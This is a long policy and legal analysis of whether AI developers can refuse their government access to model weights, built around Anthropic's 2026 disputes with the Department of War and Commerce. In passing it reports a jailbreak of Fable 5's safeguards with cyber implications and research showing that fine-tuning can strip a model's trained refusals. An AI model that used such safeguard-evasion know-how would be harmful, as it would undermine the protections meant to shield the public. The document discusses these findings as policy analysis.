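# Should Frontier AI Developers Be Able to Refuse Their Own Government Access to Model Weights?

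## What would a government gain by holding the weights?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training, which is slow and expensive, adjusts a very large file of numbers, the model weights, until the model produces good results. The weights then stay fixed. When a user types a question, a program turns the text into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Anyone who has the weights, the code that performs this arithmetic and enough suitable chips can run the model without contacting the company that trained it.

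Most users have only hosted access to a model, which means they send requests and get answers back while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. In early 2026 the US Department of War (as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025) threatened to force Anthropic to serve it on terms the company had rejected. The dispute was over contract language, but it raised the broader question of whether a developer should be able to withhold its weights from its own government. Supporters of such a power want a safeguard against officials who would use a model against the public or their political rivals. Opponents reply that a government must be able to inspect, stop or take over a dangerous system, and that no company should hold a veto over elected leaders. Both sides make assumptions about what a government could do only if it had the weights.

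The United States, at least, already has the hardware to run a frontier model. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, its supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. But a government possesses the weights only if it has a copy it can run and alter without the developer, and the laboratory did not say whether its staff may copy or alter the model.

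### The ladder of demands

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has three layers of protection. Training shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. Software around the model monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Trained refusals, filters and monitoring are together usually called safeguards. The third layer is a usage policy, which bars customers by contract from certain uses. Only the trained behavior is in the weights, and the other two layers stop applying as a government gets more access.

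| Demand | What the government can do alone | What still needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted access | Send requests, within the usage policy and the safeguards | The service itself, any change to its limits, new versions |
| Hosted access without the usage policy | Choose any use it considers lawful | The machines, and any loosening of the safeguards |
| Evaluator access | Test what the model can do, sometimes with safeguards off | A version to test, and any repair afterwards |
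| Shutdown order | Command an end to some or all use | Carrying out the command |
| Compelled operation | Decide what work the model must do | Staff and machines to do it |
| Retraining | Describe the behavior it wants | Nearly all the work of producing it |
| Possession of the weights | Run, copy and retrain the model unobserved | Better successor models |
| Control of the company | Replace the leadership and set the direction of research | Employees who choose to stay and work hard |

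The ranking is approximate, because a shutdown order gives the government no use of the model but can hurt the company more than a demand that it operate the model would.

Under hosted access, a government depends on the developer even in small matters. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and it had to rely on Anthropic and its partners for a fix. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes hosted access for classified work that deliberately keeps this dependence. The model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI operates and updates the filters, supplies no "guardrails off" models, and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

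What a government gains from removing the usage policy depends on where the model runs. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the filters would remain. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security customers, was restricted mainly by contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy there and no direct view of how the department used the model. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Once the model was on the department's systems, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. Although the dispute was formally about terms of service, Anthropic had already lost most of its practical control. The department still relied on Anthropic for every new version, because the company cannot patch an existing model and has to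 train a replacement. The court made no finding that the department could retrain Claude itself. Claude Gov therefore falls between hosted access and possession, and the public record does not place it more precisely.

A government evaluator might have any of several kinds of access to a model. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, distinguish between sampling a model's answers, inspecting its parts, fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) and modifying it directly. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test its safeguards, which did not require anyone to hand over the weights. An evaluator who works through the developer's systems learns what a model can do, and the developer can later withdraw access.

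A government can also order a shutdown without holding the weights. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the reasons for the order and announces that the company will switch both models off for all customers to comply. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The department withdrew the controls on June 30, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). A single letter could cut off every customer because the models were on machines that Anthropic could switch off, but it would not have affected a copy outside the company's control.

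Under compelled operation and retraining, the developer's own staff do the government's work. The Secretary of War raised the possibility of compelled operation in February, warning that the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The company would have kept its weights and supplied the service without its restrictions. Under compelled retraining, the company would have to make a different product. Governments already get some custom models by agreement, which differs from ordering an unwilling company to make one. Anthropic's chief executive claims in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that his company was the first frontier developer to provide custom models to national security customers.

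People tend to call government control of an AI company nationalization, but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the word "can obscure as much as it clarifies". A state need not buy the shares, since board seats and the power to dismiss the chief executive might be enough to decide what the company trains next.

### Why possession is different in kind

Every form of access listed above possession in the table requires the developer to keep doing something that it could refuse to do. A company that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it, limit the volume of requests, investigate abuse, cut off an account, improve the safeguards or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026) conclude in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer loses each of these powers over any copy that somebody else has downloaded. Zhang (2026) makes the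 same distinction in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and calls release irreversible, because the holder can copy, modify and host the model where the developer can't observe it.

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. A single copy on a classified network would not spread in that way, and officials are subject to law, inspectors and courts in a way that anonymous downloaders are not. But the developer would have no more control over that copy than over published weights. If it learned of an abuse, it could complain or sue, but it could not switch the model off. If officials promised to delete the copy, the developer would have to take their word for it.

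The remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusals, which come with the weights but are a weak barrier against someone who can keep training the model. *TamperBench* (2026), a project that measures how well safeguards survive modification, cites earlier findings that further training can suppress a model's refusals and that even training with no harmful purpose can weaken them. Toh and Jain add that the cost in published experiments has been very low. Much of that work used open models well behind today's frontier, so the cost for a current system is uncertain, but it would have to be enormously higher to be an obstacle for a government that owns supercomputers.

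If a government has only hosted access and dislikes a model's refusals, it must persuade or force the developer to retrain the model. With the weights, it could probably do that retraining itself. Making the model more capable is much harder, and the government would still want the company's people for that.

### What a seized copy leaves behind

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* examines how much a government would want the weights. The essay was written after the February dispute by jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab. He sets the legal questions aside, assumes that a determined government will get its way, and focuses on what the government would have to give up to do so.

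In his scenario, the government first forces a lab to hand over a checkpoint, a saved version of a model, on the government's terms. He calls this victory "a depreciating asset". Within a quarter the model is no longer at the frontier, and within a year it may be behind what capable hobbyists run at home. So the government demands the newest model, and finds that its training leads it to refuse work that looks like automated killing or domestic surveillance. The government then demands a version without the refusals. The lab objects that no such product exists and that nobody can properly specify one. It loses the dispute and takes twice the normal time to deliver.

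Three or four senior researchers then leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on the model's values and safety, and their teams need reorganizing. Investors start to price in the risk of seizure, which makes it harder for the lab to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government offers guarantees and takes board seats in return. Security clearances divide the staff, work slows, and customers move to competitors, so the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

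The story rests on the claim that much of a lab's value is tacit, meaning judgment and habits that nobody has written down. An agency can seize chips, data and training code, but a rival lab told to use them may struggle to fit another company's methods to its own systems. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers can leave for a competitor, and many of those who matter most are rich enough not to care about more pay. jhallard points to Meta, which hired leading researchers with packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, when he wrote, had still not caught back up with the top US labs.

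The scenario is invented, as he says himself, and several steps in its sequence of departures, falling valuations and bailouts might not happen. It also concerns a government that has access to a model but must go back to the lab to change it. A government that held the weights could change the model itself, so the fight over refusals might never take place. The departures he describes would damage the next model but not the one the government already holds.

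A copy of the weights loses value only relative to newer models, since it can still do in its third year whatever it did on the first day. That loss is serious for a state competing with foreign intelligence services or defending its networks against newer systems. jhallard accepts that some military work can do without the latest model, and applies his argument to fields such as cyberwarfare, where a small lead compounds. Reading citizens' messages may not be one of those fields. If a model is good enough for that when officials seize it, it will still be good enough a year later, so the copy's age would not protect citizens from surveillance.

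He also raises an objection to his own case. Labs can resist coercion because they depend on people who can quit, but every lab is trying to automate the work those people do. Coercion would break a company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers, whereas one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research is more like a defense contractor, which governments have long experience in handling. He admits that nobody knows how far automation will go, and that the last 50 people may keep their leverage indefinitely. Still, he thinks the most likely long-run outcome may be that a government waits until the staff matter less and then takes control without breaking anything. If he is right, the need for staff know-how limits the value of a seized copy only temporarily, which makes it a poor basis for policy.

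### Three meanings of refusal

A developer that wants to keep its weights from the state could go to court, defy the state, or rely on being unable to hand them over. In public debate, people tend to call all three "refusing".

A company that contests an order asks a judge to strike it down and accepts the ruling as binding. When the Department of War moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that shuts a supplier out of sensitive defense systems, Anthropic said it would challenge the label in court. In August 2026, it won on most of its claims in the district court.

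A company disobeys when a valid order is in force and it could comply but does not. Anthropic did not do this in either of the episodes above. In February it turned down contract terms, which a supplier may ordinarily do, and offered to help the department move to another vendor. In June it switched its models off even though it thought the Commerce Department was wrong.

Being unable to obey differs from defiance because the company's leaders could not change the result at the time. Anthropic, for example, could not have shut down the copy of Claude Gov on the department's systems even if a court had ordered it to. Inability by design would extend this to the weights themselves, through an arrangement meant to leave the developer unable to hand them over. One such arrangement is split custody, in which several parties must agree before anyone can release the weights. Defiance depends on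 executives, whom a government can prosecute, replace or win over. An arrangement that really put the weights beyond the executives' reach would hold even if the government did any of these things, but it would also prevent them from handing over the weights when they wanted to help.

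## What happened when US developers refused or complied in 2026?

At least three times in 2026, the US government pressed a frontier developer to change what it did with its models. The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions, and Anthropic refused. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, and Anthropic complied. Both decisions hurt the company. The White House asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6, so that some customers would wait longer for it.

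### The two red lines

The Department of War had worked within Anthropic's limits for about two years before it objected to them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control, and mass surveillance of Americans. Despite these exclusions, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

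In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform, and the department asked for a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his staff to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two red lines.

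Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave partly technical reasons for the limits. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also considered the limits essential to its founding purpose.

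Michael thought Anthropic was interfering in the chain of command. He objected that it wanted terms stricter than the law. He also objected that its leaders had said in a meeting on December 4 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, found little support for these complaints. The call was part of an offer to allow exceptions, she saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to Claude's use in that operation. Still, a commander who has to call Anthropic for an exception during combat has a legitimate complaint, whatever the company's motives.

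### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, recalled Hegseth praising Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and calling the company's worries "understandable". Hegseth added that the department had other vendors and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Lin later observed that using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label meant that it was a threat.

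On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. President Trump replied on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. His lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him that power.

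Michael gave the formal reasons afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the designations the next day. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

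### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The laws define a supply chain risk differently, and the two lawsuits had different results.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (three judges) |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
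| Interim decision | March 26: Lin blocks the label and both social media orders | April 8: the judges refuse to suspend the label |
| Decision on the merits | August 27: Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: the judges rule for the department, 2–1 |
| Latest known position | Still in effect in late September | Rehearing request undecided on November 20 |

The judges based their April decision largely on who would suffer more from a mistake. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the department obtains AI during a war. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar replied that a government unhappy with a model can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals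 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Lin's August ruling rested mainly on free speech. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had silently turned down the contract term. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody in the department had called them a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth had also tied the punishment to the company's attitude and rhetoric. She found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, and that the law, which Congress wrote to deal with covert sabotage by an adversary, did not fit a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She rejected a further claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

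Her decision left the other designation in place. In the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, Michael insists that Anthropic is "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, which was correct as a description of the Washington case.

The D.C. Circuit then upheld that label on grounds that matter for any developer that trains its models to refuse. The 2018 law behind the Washington case covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation in this sense. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority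 as saying that it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as denying that the law covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems to better fit the ordinary idea of a supply chain risk, in which the buyer does not know what is wrong with the product. The department knew Claude's limits, since it had spent three months negotiating over them.

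The majority's worry is still partly valid. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarizes a brief the think tank filed for the government, in which it argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. But nearly every supplier of hosted AI creates this risk, so if it is enough for a designation, the department can choose whom to punish. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, made a similar complaint in an October filing quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warned that no company can keep a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

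On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they mean that the September ruling may not last.

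### What refusal cost and what it protected

The US District Court for the Northern District of California heard evidence that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm about the government's measures. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

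Those forecasts were the company's own, and Lin's injunction largely prevented the outcome they described. The government said that Anthropic's valuation had risen during the dispute and that its federal contracts were still in place, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the department canceled its contracts with the company. Lin answered that Anthropic had been doing well under her injunction, which was little evidence of how it would do without one. A very large company with a court order in its favor could survive refusing. A smaller developer that depended on defense work might have given in before a judge could help.

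The department found other suppliers. In June, Michael said its move away from Anthropic was roughly two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. He also said the department was installing OpenAI and Google models on classified networks with minimal disruption, though he had an interest in saying so. If he is roughly right, one company's refusal did not keep frontier AI from the military for long. To deny a government a capability, developers would have to refuse together, or the one refusing would need a capability the others lacked.

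Anthropic may have had something of that kind in Mythos, a newer model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on April 17, while the department's lawyers were defending the label in court. According to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos around the same time, even though the agency is part of the department that had called Anthropic a danger. A model that officials badly want gives its developer some protection, at least until a competitor catches up.

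Neither court gave Anthropic a right to supply the government on its own terms. Lin wrote repeatedly that the department was free to choose another vendor. She protected the company's freedom to criticize officials without punishment and its right to hear the case against it before officials acted. Her free-speech finding might do little for a developer that refused a demand quietly and was punished for it. Hegseth never carried out the Defense Production Act threat, so the litigation did not test it. The courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that declines a contract, and a developer that disobeyed a direct order would be in a different position.

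### Who controlled the model

The lawsuits revealed more about who controls a model on a classified network than either side had said in public. Michael originally feared that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during an operation. On March 17 he told Lin's court that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it could not reach an installed model, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. A week later Michael filed a second declaration, in which he dropped the claim and raised only the risk of future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and that the danger was a "poisoned" new version.

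Lin thought this fear was weak too. The department and outside cloud providers test every new Claude model before use, and the department decides when to install it. But the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar fear, that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considers authorized. By then the dispute was about the next version of Claude, which only Anthropic could make, rather than the copy the department was running. Giving up control over the installed copy had not earned the company any trust. As long as the government needs new versions from a developer, it has a reason to worry about what the developer puts in them.

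The comparison with OpenAI makes the department's position harder to follow. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, under which it says it still runs the filters. That gives it far more practical power over the department's use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In an internal memorandum that the press later published, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". Whether or not the filters work well, the department accepted OpenAI, which could interfere with its service, while blacklisting Anthropic, which could not. This suggests that the department objected less to a developer's technical control than to a developer publicly telling it which lawful uses were off limits.

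The public record of these disputes contains no government request for a copy of the weights. Hegseth did demand "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models", which could be read as such a request, but the term the two sides argued over for three months concerned permitted uses. Lin's statement of the undisputed facts mentions no request for the weights, and the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel a service. Officials may have asked for the weights in private or in classified talks. They may also have seen little reason to ask, since Claude was already running on systems that Anthropic could not enter.

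### The June shutdown

The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut out everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein is a law professor who had filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the Washington case.

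Both sides agree that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said for the government's side that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and the administration turned to export controls as a last resort. He claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

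According to Anthropic, a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a handful of minor software vulnerabilities. The company said the government knew about these vulnerabilities before it allowed Fable 5's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little reason to invent a problem. But the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, which would be odd if the danger were grave and general. Hegseth also used the occasion to celebrate having expelled Anthropic from the Pentagon. The jailbreak may have been real, but a grudge against Anthropic may also have partly motivated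 the government's response.

If Sacks is right, Anthropic's compliance in June looks less simple, because the order followed a request that the company had turned down. That history also affects how voluntary the White House's request about GPT-5.6 was. Staging a release delays it and loses the developer some sales, but the weights stay where they are. The developer can in principle decline, though one that has seen a declined request become an order will not feel entirely free to do so.

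The order affected many more people than it targeted. Commerce wanted foreign nationals kept out, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone. If it had been able to check, it might have kept serving Americans. The restriction on foreign employees may have made matters worse. Rozenshtein warned that barring them from a model could remove some of the researchers needed to repair it.

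The breadth of the shutdown may also have helped to end it. Both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole US industry, and Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only the people named in the letter, the order would have hurt fewer customers, and officials could more easily have left it in place. The ability to target specific users would therefore have protected most customers in June, but it would also have made it easier for a government to single out groups of users later.

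The June episode shows the risk for a developer that makes itself only partly unable to comply with certain orders. Anthropic could not take the step requested in the letter, but it could satisfy the request with a more drastic one. A company that hosts its own models will usually have that option, because it can switch them off.

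## What can US law make a developer hand over?

Congress has never passed a law about handing model weights to the government. To get a copy from an unwilling developer, an official would have to use a law written for another purpose, most plausibly the Defense Production Act, the export control rules or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Under these laws, the government can almost certainly make a developer serve it before other customers, and it may be able to set the terms of that service. Its case for demanding a copy of the weights is weaker, and no court has tested it.

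### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Act's main power of compulsion is in Title I, at 50 U.S.C. 4511(a). The president can order that contracts he considers necessary for the national defense "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that, for a frontier developer, this means supplying the government first, with the same product that everyone else gets. Agencies use the priority power regularly, including for software, and it was not at issue in the February dispute. If computing power were short, other customers would have to wait, but the developer would not have to hand over its weights.

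The president can also "require acceptance and performance" of defense contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them, so a company that refuses to sell may be breaking the law. But Congress granted this power "for the purpose of assuring such priority", meaning the priority of defense contracts over other orders. A developer would argue that the power stops suppliers from putting other customers ahead of the government and does not let officials order whatever they like. The statute also excludes employment contracts, so an order could bind Anthropic without stopping its researchers from resigning.

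The last clause has the broadest wording. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way, in whatever amount and on whatever terms he thinks the national defense requires. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that presidents have barely used it since. Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic as one use, but *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, dates the last use to before the end of the Cold War. Either way, judges have had little occasion to decide how far the power goes.

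A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), lets a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who will not meet the company's regular terms of sale. The company may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. But all of these exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so an administration determined to get the weights could remove the exceptions for that order.

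### Existing product or new product?

Rozenshtein argues that the legality of an order depends on whether the government is demanding a product the company already makes. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe the Act lets them order products a company does not ordinarily make. Baker replies that Congress would have needed to state that power clearly, and did not. If he is right, the legality of an order would depend largely on what counts as the company's product.

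| Demand | Why it might be an existing product | Why it might be a new product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude without the usage policy | The model is the same and only the contract terms change | Anthropic offers an unrestricted service to nobody |
| Claude retrained without its refusals | The Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | Anthropic would have to build a model it does not have |
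| A copy of the weights | The file exists and costs almost nothing to copy | The developer sells the use of a model and keeps the model itself |

Rozenshtein considers the argument over the usage policy open, though he thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government. He thinks retraining looks much more like a new product. He was writing about Secretary Hegseth's threat, which concerned a service, and a demand for the weights is harder to classify.

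The government's lawyers would first argue that the weights already exist, so nobody has to design or train anything. The Act defines materials to include products and the technical information needed to use them, which could cover both the weights and the code that runs them. They would add that Anthropic had already let a copy of Claude run on systems the company could not access. On this view, an order for the weights would change only what the department may do with a file it can already access.

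Government lawyers made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock an iPhone and Apple objected to the government conscripting its engineers. The Justice Department replied in a brief that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key, which would require less work from its programmers. The FBI got into the phone another way, so no court ruled on the suggestion. In a parallel case in New York, a magistrate judge refused the government's request because, as Rozenshtein recounts, Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in judges' powers. The Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger legal basis. A developer that objects to the labor of retraining a model should expect the same reply that Apple got.

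The developer would answer that an order for steel does not entitle the Army to the steel mill. Its customers buy the use of a model, and the weights are the equipment that provides it. The regulation's exception for items a company makes only for itself closely fits such weights, unless the copies of Claude on classified networks count as sales. The word "allocate" also suggests dividing a limited supply among competing buyers, whereas a copy of the weights for the government takes nothing from any other customer. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a finding that a material is "scarce and critical" as a condition of using Title I at all. It would be hard to show that a file that can be copied is scarce, but the statute seems to require the finding only when the president controls a material's general distribution in the civilian market,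 so the requirement may not help a company that receives a single order.

The developer's best argument comes from the history of the Defense Production Act. The 1950 version had a separate title that let the president requisition property for the national defense and pay for it afterwards, but Congress let that title expire in 1953. If the president could already take property by placing a contract or issuing an allocation order, Congress would hardly have needed a separate requisition power with its own procedures.

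On balance, the developer has the better case for withholding the weights of a model it has hosted only on its own machines. Its case is weaker for a model such as Claude Gov, where the dispute would mostly be about whether the department could copy and alter a model it already runs. In both cases, the government could more easily justify making the developer run the model for it than making it hand over the weights, because the Act clearly covers services.

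### The power to ask questions

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their training runs, their safety test results, who held the weights of their most powerful models, and how those weights were protected. The order did not require developers to hand over the weights themselves. President Trump rescinded it in 2025.

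An official could argue that the weights are information, and the power does extend to inspecting a company's records and property. But the government has mostly used it to survey defense-related industries. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Commerce Department last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, and the first President Bush objected in 1992 to peacetime surveys as an intrusion on business. Inspecting property also does not normally include taking it away. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, considered whether the Trump administration could make companies submit models for review before release, and concluded that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". An order to let officials test the model on the developer's premises would be easier to defend, and would give them evaluator access but no copy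 of the model.

### An act that keeps expiring

All of these compulsory powers are temporary. The Act lapsed for several weeks in the fall of 2025 before Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A later extension ran to September 30. Congress then included the Act in a stopgap spending bill (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*), which Trump signed on September 2 (The National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The Senate's August text moves the expiry date to December 11, 2026, and changes nothing else in the Act (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

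If Congress does nothing by December 11, the president loses the power to issue new orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act. A few sections of the Act survive any lapse, but the Congressional Research Service does not list section 4511 among them. Another short extension is quite possible, since The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will either fund the government for the year or pass one more stopgap, with expiring programs attached. A pending House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and limit Title I to declared emergencies, though the president declares many of those himself.

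### Export controls can only stop a transfer

The Commerce Department based its June directive to Anthropic on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. The department usually controls an item by putting it on a list. The Biden administration had planned to list model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. In June, the department instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department can send such a letter without public rulemaking, so a company's ordinary business can suddenly require a license.

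Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the letter doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the weights or the code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

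Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by distillation, which means training another model on a large number of the original model's answers. Anthropic has complained of this. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which machines run. A patient person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is difficult to see why the possibility of distillation should make offering a chat service one.

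The export regulations fit the weights better than they fit the chat service. Harvard Law Review agrees with Rozenshtein that the weights are probably the controlled technology, so a developer that lets a foreign employee work with them directly has probably released them. But the regulations only allow Commerce to keep weights from reaching foreigners. A license requirement forbids transfers without permission, so a developer that transfers nothing has complied. Officers can seize an item that someone is exporting illegally, but that power does not cover a file on the developer's own server in the United States.

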